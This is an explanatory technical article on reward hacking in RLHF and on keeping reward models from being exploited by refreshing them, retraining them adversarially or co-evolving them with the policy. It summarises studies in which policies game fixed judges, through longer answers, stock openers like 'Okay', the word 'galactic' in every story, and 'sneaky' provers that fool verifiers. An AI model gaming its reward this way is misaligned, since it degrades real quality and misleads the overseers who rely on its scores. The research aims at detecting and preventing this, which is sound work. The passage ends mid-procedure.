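# Training the reward model alongside the policy to prevent reward hacking in open-ended reinforcement learning

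## Why a fixed judge gets exploited, and three ways to keep it changing

In reinforcement learning, a system produces an output, a scoring rule gives that output a number (the reward), and an algorithm adjusts the system to make outputs similar to the high-scoring ones more likely. Companies that build large language models use reinforcement learning after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to write by predicting the next word in a very large body of text. Researchers call the model being trained the *policy*, a term for a rule for choosing actions. Here, an action is a response to a prompt.

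For some tasks, a short program can compute the reward by comparing a mathematical answer with the known solution or running code against tests. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, describe these verifiable rewards as the current standard and note that training can continue much longer with them than with a learned score.

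No such program exists for open-ended work such as stories, advice, counselling or research reports. People can roughly tell a good story from a bad one, but reinforcement learning needs judgments faster than people can give them. In the runs that Baldo and colleagues report, 512 responses were scored at each of 200 steps, or about 100,000 per run. So developers train a second model to predict people's judgments and use it to score the responses. Any learned model in this role is a *judge*. Some judges write out an assessment. A *reward model* is a judge that returns a single number, and developers usually train it on people's choices between two responses. The judge is meant to measure *true quality*, which nobody observes directly during training.

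One alternative is a *rubric*, a written list of criteria that a language model checks each response against. Baldo and colleagues still see a use for reward models because a rubric rewards only what its writers thought to include, while human choices can carry information that is hard to spell out. They also cite a finding that psychiatrists agree poorly when they rate model responses with a shared, calibrated rubric. Even with a rubric, a learned judge still has to decide whether a response meets each criterion.

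### One cycle of training

The usual procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It starts from a policy already trained on example answers written by people and has three steps.

The developers first collect *preference pairs*. The policy writes two responses to the same prompt, and an annotator marks the better one. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that annotators compare answers instead of writing ideal ones because ideal answers are slow and expensive to produce, and because for qualities like tone or creativity there is no single correct response to copy. Their running example comes from PRISM, a public dataset of human feedback on several language models. Someone asks who the South African president is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma"; another names Cyril Ramaphosa and advises the reader to check a recent source. The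 annotator prefers the second answer, which is more accurate but also longer and more cautious. The label does not record which of these properties led to the preference, so a reward model has to infer it from many pairs and can get it wrong.

In the second step the developers fit the reward model. They take a pretrained language model, remove its output layer and attach one that produces a single number r(x, y) for a prompt x and response y. The standard assumption, the Bradley-Terry model, is that the chance of an annotator preferring response y⁺ to response y⁻ depends only on the difference between their scores:

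P(y⁺ preferred to y⁻ | x) = σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Training then minimises the average, over all n labelled pairs, of

−ln σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

with y⁺ as the response the annotator chose. If the two scores are equal, the model predicts a 50 per cent chance and the loss is 0.69. If the chosen response leads by 2 points, the prediction is 88 per cent and the loss drops to 0.13; if it trails by 2 points, the loss is 2.13. As Liu and colleagues point out, only differences enter the formula, so adding a constant to every score changes nothing. A score of 7 has no meaning on its own. It only predicts that annotators would prefer this response to one with a score of 5.

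The third step trains the policy. It writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes the better-scoring ones more probable. In GRPO, a common choice, the policy writes a group of responses to each prompt, and the algorithm raises the probability of those that score above the group's mean and lowers the rest. Developers normally subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting policy, so that the quantity the algorithm maximises is

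r(x, y) − τ · ln[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

Here π(y | x) is the probability the current policy gives the response, π₀(y | x) is the probability under the starting policy, and τ sets the strength of the penalty. The average of that logarithm over the current policy's own responses is the *KL divergence* between the two policies, measured in nats. It is zero when the policies behave identically and grows as their response probabilities diverge. A response that the current policy produces 7.4 times as often as the starting policy contributes 2 nats.

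### What goes wrong

The penalty is there because the reward model is reliable only on some outputs. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, describe this problem as distribution shift. The reward model learned from responses that the starting policy wrote, but training changes how the policy writes, so the reward model eventually scores text unlike anything in its preference pairs. It scores some of that text too high and some too low. The algorithm moves the policy towards the responses that score too high and away from those that score too low, so the overestimates accumulate.

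Answer length is the standard example of a policy exploiting a fixed reward model. It appears in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), the first paper to measure this effect carefully. Suppose the longer answer was the better one in every labelled pair. The reward model then scores longer answers higher without limit, so the policy lengthens its answers. This helps at first, but the policy continues after extra length stops adding anything.

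*Overoptimisation* occurs when further training raises the judge's score while true quality falls. It is an instance of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The underlying behaviour is *reward hacking*, in which the policy gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the judge rather than by producing better work.

Gao and colleagues show that ordinary noise in the judge would slow the rise in true quality but not reverse it. If the score equals true quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with equal variance, then selecting for high scores selects equally for quality and noise. True quality therefore keeps rising, at half the rate of the score. A decline requires another cause or differently distributed noise, and they expect it to come mostly from the distribution shift just described.

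In 2026, Baldo and colleagues observed this when they trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model on counselling and creative writing. The counselling reward model was trained on the preferences of clinical psychologists, and the writing one on human preferences between stories. Both reward models stayed fixed, and their scores rose steadily. But between the best checkpoint and the last step, the counselling policy fell from 3.69 to 3.37 on MindEval, a separate benchmark of mental-health conversations, and the writing policy fell from 58.9 to 54.8 on EQ-Bench, a creative writing benchmark. Selecting the best checkpoint slightly exaggerates any peak, but the averages over the last quarter of training, 3.39 and 56.0, were also well down. Both benchmarks are only estimates of true quality.

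The outputs show the problem more clearly than the averages do. By the end of training, about 60 per cent of the counselling replies opened with "Okay", up from almost none, and nearly every story contained the word "galactic", regardless of the prompt. Baldo and colleagues say that one reply starting with "Okay" is harmless. The damage comes when a small preference in the reward model spreads to most of what the policy writes.

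### The shape of the decline

Finding the point where true quality starts to fall requires measuring it repeatedly during training, and human labels cost too much for that. Gao and colleagues therefore replaced the humans with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, known as the *gold* reward model, and treated its scores as true quality. They used it to label 100,000 preference pairs, then trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They trained a policy against each smaller model and scored the policy's outputs with the gold model throughout training.

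The small model's score kept rising. The gold score rose and then fell, and for reinforcement learning it followed

R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy and R is the gain in gold score over that policy. The constant α describes how much each unit of distance brings at first, and β describes how quickly that return wears away.

The slope of the curve is α − β − β ln d. With α = 1 and β = 0.4, which are illustrative values not fitted to any experiment, the slope reaches zero when ln d = α/β − 1 = 1.5. Quality therefore peaks at d ≈ 4.5, a KL divergence of about 20 nats. It falls back to its starting level when ln d = α/β = 2.5, at d ≈ 12.2, or about 148 nats.

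| d | KL divergence (nats) | Gain in true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.45 |
| 4.5 | 20 | 1.79 |
| 8 | 64 | 1.35 |
| 12.2 | 148 | 0 |
| 15 | 225 | −1.25 |

Quality stays within 3 per cent of its best between about 12 and 30 nats of KL divergence, so a developer who knew roughly where the peak was could stop there and lose little. But in a real run the developer sees only the judge's score, which doesn't show when quality starts to fall. For any α and β, the gain in quality falls to zero at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak.

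The formula has infinite slope at the origin and probably fails very close to it. It comes from one family of prompts and mostly default training settings. The gold model is also only a stand-in, and the experiment leaves out a second source of error, which is any difference between annotators' labels and what people actually want. Gao and colleagues say their models were too weak to manipulate a judge deliberately, and they advise against extrapolating to models that could.

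They also tested a KL penalty. With the penalty, training settled at a smaller distance from the starting policy, but the gold score at any given distance was the same as without it, so the penalty worked like stopping early. They warn that this finding may depend heavily on training settings. Keeping the policy close to its starting point reduces the harm, but it doesn't correct the judge's errors or raise the limit on how much the policy can improve, which explains much of the interest in changing the judge. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), also objects that KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved but not in which direction. For example, a shift to a flattering tone can add very little divergence.

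Collecting more labels before training helps, but the gains grow slowly. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) conclude that the best achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL budget, the distance the policy may move. The smaller quantity sets the limit, so a budget far above log M brings no further benefit and risks overoptimisation. They tested the effect of M with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000, a five-hundredfold increase that multiplies √log M by only 1.4. In the main test the square-root form fitted barely better than plain log M (R² of 0.992 against 0.990), so the exact formula is less certain than the steeply diminishing returns. They used no human labels, and they selected or reweighted a fixed model's responses instead of training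 a policy.

Their theory also assumes that someone picks the pairs in advance, without knowing anything about which responses are good. A developer who gathers labels during training can instead pick pairs using the policy's own outputs, which show what kinds of response the judge will have to score next.

### Refresh, adversarial retraining and co-evolution

The three main ways to use that information differ in which data update the judge and in who or what labels the data.

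A *refresh* retrains the judge on newly labelled outputs of the current policy, known as *on-policy data*. In the scheme Wolf and colleagues study, the latest policy writes two responses to each prompt, a labeller marks the better one, and the developers fit a new reward model, with or without the older pairs mixed in. They then train the policy again and repeat the cycle. The labellers are people in the original method and a gold reward model in simulations. A refresh doesn't select which of the policy's outputs to label, so many of the new labels confirm scores that the judge already had right.

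*Adversarial retraining* updates the judge on outputs selected because they fool it, typically poor responses with high scores. People, another model or the policy itself can search for these outputs, sometimes with an automated search procedure. Each label corrects a known error, so it should be more useful than a label on an average output. Because the judge's own score is in doubt, a person or a separate, more reliable model can decide whether an output really is poor. Sometimes the answer is known in advance. For example, a developer who corrupts the facts in a sound response but leaves the formatting alone already knows which version is worse.

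*Co-evolution* updates the judge and policy in the same training loop, training each on what the other produces. The judge may change every few steps, instead of staying frozen for a whole round of policy training as in a refresh, so the policy has less time to exploit any one version. People cannot label each new batch that quickly, so the judge's training signal has to come from a source that needs no new human labels, such as existing human preferences, reference answers or an automatic check. In some versions, the judge learns to mark down whatever the policy has just found to score well. These versions are also adversarial retraining, since the categories overlap in practice.

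*EvoRS (2026)*, a study of reinforcement learning for writing and role-play, reports that besides being exploited, a fixed judge can stop distinguishing one response from another. If all the responses in a group score nearly the same, an algorithm that compares each score with the group's mean has almost nothing to learn from.

### Outside evidence

A judge cannot correct itself from its own verdicts alone. If a judge that overrates long answers also labels the new preference pairs, it will tend to favor the long answers, and retraining on those labels will reinforce the fault. Adding the policy's judgments may not help, because the policy has learned from that judge. Wang and colleagues warn that a judge and policy that adapt to each other without outside grounding can settle on shared shortcuts. They cite URPO, a system in which purely self-generated rewards often failed to produce a reliable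 judge.

All three approaches therefore need some *outside evidence*, meaning information about true quality that neither the judge nor the policy produced. It can enter once, at the start, or continually. The main kinds are:

- human labels, whether choices between two responses or ratings of single ones;
- answers written by experts, which give the judge an example of good work to compare with the policy's attempt;
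- rule-based checks, such as a unit test or a comparison with a known answer, which in open-ended work usually cover only part of what matters;
- verdicts from a separate model, which are cheap but bring in that model's own blind spots.

A separate model is the weakest of these kinds of outside evidence. It may well share the judge's faults if the two were trained on similar data, and then it isn't independent evidence.

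It is not yet known whether any of these methods ends the exploitation. Wolf and colleagues list three possible outcomes of repeated refreshing: it resolves overoptimisation, merely postpones it, or sets off a cycle in which each repair leads to a new exploit. Adversarial retraining and co-evolution could have the same outcomes. Postponement would move the peak of the curve above to a larger KL divergence, with quality still falling beyond it, whereas a real solution would prevent the fall however long training continued. A run that stops before the new peak cannot show which has happened. There is already some reason to doubt that retraining is a real solution, since Baldo and colleagues found that retraining their reward model on the faults they had discovered did not prevent reward hacking. Postponement could still be good enough for a developer who needs only limited further training,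 provided that the labels and computing time cost less than the improvement is worth.

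## Refreshing the judge with new labels

In a refresh, labellers compare new responses from the current policy, and the developers retrain the judge on those labels before policy training continues. In each round, the developers also decide which older labelled pairs to keep, whether to go on using the earlier reward models, and where to restart the policy.

The first round is ordinary RLHF. From the second round on, the new pairs show habits the policy has picked up in training. If it has started to pad its answers, some pairs will contain a padded answer and a more concise one. An annotator who prefers the concise one provides evidence against padding that was missing from the first reward model's training data.

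Refreshing the judge with new labels works only while the policy's outputs still vary. A reward model learns from differences in score, so it learns nothing from a pair about a flaw that both responses share. In the counselling run of Baldo and colleagues, about 60 per cent of replies came to open with "Okay". At that rate, if the two replies in a pair are independent, about 48 per cent of pairs include exactly one such reply. At 99 per cent, only 2 per cent of pairs do. A late refresh can therefore miss the most widespread faults, unless the labellers also compare new responses with those of an earlier policy.

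### Where the method comes from

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues updated the reward model with new human labels throughout training. They trained policies to play Atari games and move simulated robots without showing them the real score. Contractors compared pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and most comparisons took three to five seconds. Three processes ran asynchronously: the policy learned from the current reward model, the software sent new pairs of clips to a person, and the software refitted the reward model to all the comparisons so far. Christiano and colleagues report that collecting feedback during training improved performance and prevented the policy from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward.

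Five years later, researchers at Anthropic applied the same idea to language models of up to 52 billion parameters in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones et al., 2022). They updated the reward model and the policy roughly once a week. Crowdworkers talked to the newest policies and chose between two responses at each turn, which gave the reward model many more comparisons between good answers. Crowdworkers rated the resulting assistants more highly than ones trained on a fixed dataset.

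In the same paper, Bai and colleagues also tested for exploitation. They split their preference data in half and fitted a reward model to each half, then trained a policy against one model and scored it with the other. The two models' scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples. After that, the model used for training gave higher scores, which suggests that the policy was exploiting that model's particular errors.

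Wolf and colleagues tracked overoptimisation from one round to the next, which neither of the papers above did. They ran a simulation in which a gold reward model of 7 billion parameters replaced the human labellers. The policy had 410 million parameters, and the reward models had 70 or 160 million. In each round, they collected preferences on 1,000 instructions from AlpacaFarm, a public set of requests to an assistant, and then trained the policy for 6,000 steps. They ran four rounds for each configuration and repeated nearly all of them with eight random seeds. Their KL penalty coefficient was only 0.0001, so a policy 200 nats from its reference lost 0.02 points of reward. That left the policy free to exploit the reward model and made the damage easy to measure.

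### Which labels to keep

By the fourth round, a developer has four sets of 1,000 pairs, each from a different policy. Wolf and colleagues compared training the reward model on the newest set alone, on all four sets, and on 1,000 pairs sampled from across all four. To isolate the effect of this choice, they restarted the policy from its original state in every round and used only the newest reward model.

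Keeping all the data worked best, and its lead was clearest between 50 and 200 nats of KL divergence. Beyond about 200 nats, the first-round policy collapsed to negative gold scores, while the fourth-round policies stayed positive under all three options.

By round four, the full dataset was both more varied and four times as large as the others, and either difference could explain its lead. The sampled mixture had the same variety but was only the size of a single set, and it did only slightly better than the newest set alone. Most of the advantage therefore seems to come from having more labels.

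However, fresh labels help even without an increase in the amount of data. A reward model trained only on the newest set uses 1,000 pairs, as many as in the first round, yet the policies trained against it held up far better. This comparison is the least certain of the three because only the newest-only configuration ran with four seeds instead of eight.

Old labels may also be useful because of the restart. A policy reset to its original state initially writes the same kind of responses as before, and the newest set contains few examples of these. Using all the pairs gives the reward model evidence about every stage of the policy's training. However, the training set grows with every round, so fitting the reward model takes longer each time.

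### Whether to keep the old judges

A developer can also keep the earlier reward models, each trained on the labels from its own round, and combine them. Wolf and colleagues tried averaging the scores, taking the lowest score, and averaging the models' parameters. Taking the lowest score is appealing because a bad response then earns a high reward only if every model scores it too highly.

With the 70-million-parameter reward models, no combination gave a significant gain over using the newest one. With 160 million parameters, averaging the scores and taking the lowest score both improved results substantially, and by the fourth round they nearly matched keeping all the data. Both methods run every stored reward model on every response, whereas averaging the parameters produces a single model to run.

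### Where to restart the policy

The last choice is what to do with the policy after fitting the new reward model. Wolf and colleagues compared going back to the original policy, continuing from the latest one, and starting somewhere between the two. For the in-between option, they averaged parameters:

new start = (1 − η) · previous start + η · previous trained policy

With η = 1, this is the same as continuing from the latest policy. Smaller values undo part of the last round's training.

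Restarting from the original policy was the most robust choice. Policies that continued from their latest state became overoptimised again in the second round, and their mean gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. Policies that restarted from the original state with the same label-sampling scheme improved in every round, so the reward model was not the main problem.

Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure to a loss of variety. Long training concentrates the policy on a few kinds of response. Reinforcement learning can only make a response more likely if the policy sometimes produces it, so a new reward model can do little to improve a policy that has almost stopped writing good answers. New preference pairs sampled from this policy are also less informative, for the reason given earlier.

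The in-between option improved steadily on average, and more so with the larger reward model, but it could not recover runs that had become badly overoptimised. Restarting also has a drawback. It discards all earlier policy training, so the policy can never move further from its original state than one round of training takes it.

### What four rounds achieved

When Wolf and colleagues kept all the data and restarted the policy, the gap between the reward model's score and the gold score narrowed in every round, and the gold score at a given KL divergence rose. The gains became small after the third round. Some overoptimisation remained after the fourth, whichever options they chose.

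Average scores understate the remaining disagreement between the two reward models, because the models can have similar averages but differ on the highest-scoring responses, which have the most influence on the policy's training. Wolf and colleagues therefore also compared the two models' full score distributions, after putting the scores on a common scale. The distributions moved apart again at high KL divergence in every round, most sharply in the first.

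They also explain why repeating the cycle need not converge. Their argument uses performative prediction, a branch of learning theory about models that change the data they are later applied to. A reward model is *performatively stable* if training a policy against it and then refitting it to that policy's outputs gives the same reward model back. An existing theorem guarantees steady convergence to a stable reward model under certain conditions, including that a small change in the reward model causes only a small change in the policy's outputs. Policy training generally breaks this condition, because a slight change in scores can make a very different kind of response score highest.

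The simulation is small, and its results may not carry over to current models. Baldo and colleagues trained a policy about 85 times as large. Even within the experiment, going from 70 to 160 million parameters changed which ways of combining reward models were worth using. The gold model also has one fixed set of preferences, whereas human annotators disagree with each other, get tired, and may find longer or stranger outputs harder to judge. The comparison between keeping and discarding labels probably depends least on these details, because more data helps almost any reward model. The advice about restarting is less certain, and two of the methods below do well without restarting.

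### Updating as the labels arrive

With this kind of refresh, the judge stays frozen for thousands of policy steps, during which its accuracy can fall. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, measured this in an unusual setting, where the policy is itself a judge that learns to critique two responses and pick the better one. A second model scores the critiques. When they froze the second model, its accuracy gradually fell as the policy changed. When they updated it before every policy step, its accuracy stayed high and the policy ended up better. They could update it this often because part of the data already had human-written critiques, which another language model could compare with the new ones. Most open-ended tasks have no such stored references, so updating the judge often means collecting new labels often.

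Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, updated both models after every 64 labels. They work at Google DeepMind and used a policy and a reward model built on Gemma, each with about 9 billion parameters. The labels came from a larger reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. Each cycle has four steps:

1. The policy writes 16 responses to each of 64 prompts.
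2. The algorithm selects two of the 16 for each prompt, and the labeller chooses between them.
3. The reward model makes one small update on the 64 choices.
4. The policy makes two small updates using the new reward model, one on the same prompts and one on 64 further prompts that nobody labels.

The algorithm never restarts the policy or the reward model. It limits how fast the policy changes by penalising the policy's distance from a running average of its recent parameters, rather than from the original policy.

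#### Choosing the pair

Labels are most useful where the reward model is uncertain. To measure that uncertainty, Asghari and colleagues attached 100 small networks to the reward model, each of which estimates the probability that a labeller would prefer the first response in a pair to the second. The networks start from different random values, so their estimates differ until they have been trained on enough relevant data. Sixteen responses make 120 possible pairs, and the algorithm sends the labeller the pair on which the 100 estimates vary most.

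The networks' estimates can average 0.5 whether or not they vary. If half the networks estimate a 0.9 probability that the first response is better and half estimate 0.1, the variance is 0.16, and a label will show which half is wrong. If they all estimate 0.5, the variance is zero. All of them rate the responses as equally good, so a label would provide very little information.

One prompt in the paper is to classify a comment about water intake as positive or negative. The pair of responses with the lowest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which mean the same thing. The pair with the highest variance was "positive" and "Neutral.", where the choice decides how the comment is classified.

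Christiano and colleagues had already selected clips by the disagreement among several reward models and found that this hurt performance in some tasks, so the method isn't certain to help. It can also find only errors that the networks disagree about. If all 100 overrate long answers, their estimates will agree, and the algorithm will have no basis for choosing comparisons that test the effect of length.

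#### The affirmative nudge

In earlier algorithms that continually updated both the reward model and the policy, the win rate rose for a while and then "tanked", as Asghari and colleagues put it. Going back to an earlier checkpoint or lowering the learning rate helped, but both limited how good the policy became.

Their own solution is a small change to the policy's reward signal. For a response y compared with another response y′, the original signal is

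p(y preferred to y′) − ½

where p comes from the reward model. A positive signal makes y more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. The algorithm uses each pair in both orders, so if p is 0.8, the better response gets +0.3 and the worse one −0.3. The *affirmative nudge* adds a small positive constant ε to every signal. With ε = 0.05, a value chosen here for illustration, the signals become +0.35 and −0.25. The policy still moves towards the better response, but it now gets slightly more encouragement than discouragement overall.

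The nudge prevented the collapse without requiring a change to the learning rate. Asghari and colleagues don't explain why earlier algorithms collapsed or why the nudge helps. One plausible explanation is that a negative signal takes probability away from a response without specifying where it should go, so some may go to text that the policy has never sampled and the reward model has never scored. Over many updates, this could push the policy away from sensible writing altogether. The nudge would counteract this by keeping probability on responses that the policy produces.

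It is also unclear whether the collapse was overoptimisation. If it was, the reward model's score would have kept rising while the win rate fell, but Asghari and colleagues report only the win rate. Unstable training could equally have caused the collapse.

#### How many labels it needs

The main comparison is with offline training, which collects all its labels from the original policy, fits one reward model and then trains the policy. With fewer than 20,000 labels, the new algorithm matched the win rate that offline training reached with 200,000. The offline run kept its best checkpoint, so overoptimisation late in training doesn't explain why it needed more labels.

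Asghari and colleagues also tested a periodic refresh, which collected 25,600 labels per round, kept all the earlier ones and retrained both models from scratch each time. This is close to the method that worked best for Wolf and colleagues. The refresh also did much better than offline training. Shorter rounds would have helped further, but they would have required more frequent retraining from scratch, which small continual updates avoid.

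Asghari and colleagues measured a tenfold reduction in the number of labels needed. Their thousandfold figure, in which 1 million labels would achieve the same result as 1 billion, is an extrapolation. They had 200,000 training prompts, with one label for each, and extended a two-parameter curve fitted to those results. For offline training, the curve extends to 5,000 times as many labels as they had.

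Even that depends on simulated labels, and the model that supplied them also judged the final policies. A simulator provides labels immediately, but with human annotators, training would pause for each of the roughly 312 batches needed to reach 20,000 labels, unless the developers let labelling and training overlap, as Christiano and colleagues did.

### Reweighting the old labels

If new labels are too slow or expensive to collect, a developer can try to make better use of the old ones. In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) retrain the reward model on the original preference pairs but give more weight to pairs whose responses the current policy would be likely to generate. "Off-policy" means that the data came from a different policy, here the starting one.

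The weight follows from a standard identity. Write ℓ for the reward model's loss on one labelled pair, as defined in the previous section. The developers want to minimise its average over pairs from the current policy π, but they only have pairs from the starting policy π₀. If P(pair) and P₀(pair) are the probabilities of a labelled pair under the two policies, then

average of ℓ under π = Σ P(pair) · ℓ = Σ P₀(pair) · [P(pair) / P₀(pair)] · ℓ

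The right-hand side is an average over the old pairs, with each loss multiplied by the ratio in brackets. That ratio is the weight. The probability of a labelled pair is the product of four factors: the chance of drawing the prompt, the chance that the policy writes y⁺, the chance that it writes y⁻, and the chance that the annotator prefers y⁺. The first and last don't depend on the policy, so they cancel:

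w = [π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x)] · [π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x)]

If the current policy is 7.4 times as likely as the starting one to write each response in a pair, the pair gets a weight of about 55. If it is twice as likely to write one response and half as likely to write the other, the weight is 1. The calculation uses only the probabilities that the two policies give to the old responses, so it needs no new responses or labels.

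#### Why more of the same labels may not help

Ackermann and colleagues argue that a reward model fitted only to the starting policy's outputs can remain wrong for the current policy even with unlimited labels. Suppose, for example, that true quality rises with answer length up to 300 words and then falls, and that the reward model can only fit a straight line. The starting policy writes between 100 and 200 words, so the best-fitting line slopes upwards. A million more labels from the same policy would make the estimate of the slope more precise, but the line would still slope upwards. Once training has pushed the answers to 500 words, the reward model still gives longer answers higher scores, even though slightly shorter ones would be better.

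Let r₀ be the reward model with the lowest possible loss on the starting policy's pairs, and r* the one with the lowest possible loss on the current policy's pairs. By definition, r₀ can't do better than r* on the current policy's pairs, and it will usually do worse. Fitting the reward model to more labels on the starting policy's pairs brings it closer to r₀, but training the current policy requires r*.

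The argument depends on Ackermann and colleagues' assumption that real reward models are too simple to match human preferences everywhere. If a reward model could match them exactly, the same model would be best for both policies, and training on enough varied labels would produce it. The assumption is reasonable, but it doesn't establish how much of the error in practice comes from the reward model's simplicity and how much comes from having too few labels.

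#### When reweighting fails

In the length example, reweighting works if the starting policy occasionally wrote 500-word answers, because the few pairs containing them then count heavily and turn the line downwards. If it never wrote them, there is nothing to reweight. A language model gives every possible response some probability above zero, so the formula always has a value, but a finite set of labels may contain no examples of what the policy now does. Correcting a habit that emerged entirely during training therefore requires new labels.

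The second problem is noise, because when a few pairs have very large weights, the reward model depends almost entirely on them, including any mistakes in their labels. Ackermann and colleagues prove an upper bound on the expected error that grows in proportion to the largest weight but shrinks only with the square root of the number of labels. If the largest weight doubles, keeping the same bound takes about four times as many labels.

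Long responses make this much worse because a response's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, the word fragments the model writes one at a time. If the current policy is 10 per cent more likely to write each token, the ratio for a 100-token response is about 14,000, and the weight for a pair of such responses is about 190 million.

Ackermann and colleagues therefore flatten the weights by raising them to a small power, which was 0.001 in their main language-model experiments. This step alone reduces a weight of 190 million to 1.02. It removes the noise but also most of the correction, so the reward model trains on something close to the original data. They also tried powers up to 0.03, which would reduce the same weight to 1.8. Every power they tried did better than ordinary training, with no clear trend among them.

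The method also requires the starting policy's probability for each labelled response. A developer who bought the preference data, or collected it from several models without keeping those models, may not have these probabilities.

#### How much of the gain comes from the judge

In the main test, policies learned to summarise Reddit posts, and an 8-billion-parameter gold model compared their summaries with reference ones. For a 1-billion-parameter policy, summaries from ordinary RLHF won 62.9 per cent of the comparisons. Those from the new method won 71.4 per cent after one retraining of the reward model and 73.6 per cent after two, averaged over three seeds. The gains on short chatbot requests were smaller, about 3 to 4 percentage points.

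However, Ackermann and colleagues changed something else as well. After each retraining, they measured the KL penalty from the current policy instead of the original one, on the grounds that the reward model should now be accurate there. Their tests of the separate parts, with one seed each, show how much this matters:

| Training method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary RLHF | 59.6% |
| Moved KL reference, original reward model | 67.5% |
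| Moved KL reference, reward model retrained once | 68.6% |
| Moved KL reference, reward model retrained twice | 71.7% |

Moving the reference accounts for most of the improvement. Retraining the reward model adds 1 to 4 points, but results in the main test varied by about 2 to 3 points between seeds. This is weak evidence that reweighting itself helps, and it fits with how little the flattened weights change. Further retraining soon stopped helping, with a win rate of 74.4 per cent after three retrainings and 74.9 after four.

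These runs also qualify the advice to restart the policy. Ackermann and colleagues continued from the latest policy and penalised distance from it, the same approach that failed badly for Wolf and colleagues. The strength of the penalty may explain the difference. Ackermann and colleagues set it to 0.05, 500 times the value Wolf and colleagues used, although the two reward scales may not be comparable. Their policy had therefore probably degraded less before each new reward model arrived. Asghari and colleagues also continue from the latest policy, and their continual updates give it even less time to exploit any one version of the reward model. Continuing seems safe if the policy is still in good condition, but a policy that has already collapsed needs to go back to an earlier state.

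None of the comparisons included fresh labels from the gold model, so it remains unknown how well reweighting can substitute for them. One alternative labelled fresh responses without an outside judge. It sampled ten responses to a prompt, grouped those with the same meaning, and treated a response from the largest group as better than one from another group. In Ackermann and colleagues' version, retraining the reward model on these labels gave an average win rate of 57.1 per cent, compared with 62.9 per cent for ordinary RLHF, though the results varied widely between seeds.

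## Retraining the judge on outputs that fool it

Adversarial retraining is more selective than a refresh because it concentrates on the responses the judge gets wrong. Amodei, Olah and colleagues suggested a version of this in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), before RLHF for language models existed. They proposed making the reward function an agent that looks for situations the trained system rates highly and a person rates poorly. They did not build it, and having people check every candidate would have been expensive.

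A developer must first decide where to get outputs that fool the judge. The easier option is to keep training the policy after the quality of its outputs starts to fall, and collect those later outputs. The other is to train a separate model solely to find the judge's errors.

### The policy's own outputs or a dedicated search

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried both at OpenAI in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. They used grade-school math problems, where a program can check the final answer, so they always knew which solutions were wrong. The judge, which they call the verifier, scored solutions written by a policy, which they call the prover.

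In the version with a dedicated search, a prompt gave the prover one of two roles. The prover earned reward for solutions that the verifier scored highly, provided they were correct in the "helpful" role or incorrect in the "sneaky" role. After each round, Kirchner and colleagues trained a new verifier from the same initial weights on solutions from the original prover and all the rounds so far. In the other version, the prover had no role and its only reward was the verifier's score, as in ordinary RLHF. They trained this prover until fewer than 20 per cent of its answers were correct, then trained the next verifier on correct and incorrect solutions from the whole run.

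Both versions generally made the verifier harder to exploit, but training against the sneaky prover gave broader protection. Verifiers trained this way withstood three kinds of attack for more training steps, including plain optimisation of their score. Verifiers trained on the ordinary prover's outputs also withstood plain optimisation for longer, but became more robust to sneaky provers only in some cases. The comparison isn't exact because the two versions used different stopping rules and separately tuned data mixtures.

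A dedicated search can also fail in a way that matters for open-ended work. Under one variant of the reward, the verifier did not become steadily more robust. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the helpful and sneaky provers quickly developed different styles, so the verifier could tell them apart without learning to spot mistakes.

Their method needs known answers, so it can't be applied directly to essays or advice. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025), Bukharin, Qian and colleagues at NVIDIA and the Georgia Institute of Technology developed Adv-RM, a method whose search doesn't need known answers.

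A simulation with a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model compared the dedicated search with an easier source of outputs that fool the judge, a policy trained for three times as many steps as gave the best result. An output counted as fooling the judge if the judge scored it above another response to the same prompt but the gold model scored it below that response. By this test, 8 per cent of the over-optimised policy's outputs fooled the judge, compared with 99 per cent of the search's. Under a stricter test, which also required a gold score far below the normal range, the figures were 3 and 93 per cent.

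The 8 per cent is low because many of the late outputs were still good responses with a small quirk, such as too much formatting. The comparison also slightly favours the search, because Bukharin and colleagues generated four attacks per prompt and kept the most promising.

The difference determines whether anyone has to label the outputs. At 8 per cent, a developer would need to check about 12,000 outputs to find 1,000 that fool the judge. At 99 per cent, the developer can treat every output as a bad response and skip the checking, as Bukharin and colleagues do. However, the late outputs have the advantage of showing errors that the policy actually exploits, whereas a search may find errors that the policy would never have reached.

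### How Adv-RM works

Without known answers or human labels, the method needs some other sign that a high-scoring response is poor. It uses a second reward model as a cross-check. The full procedure is:

1. Take the reward model to be tested, R₁, and a second reward model, R₂. Rescale both so that their scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
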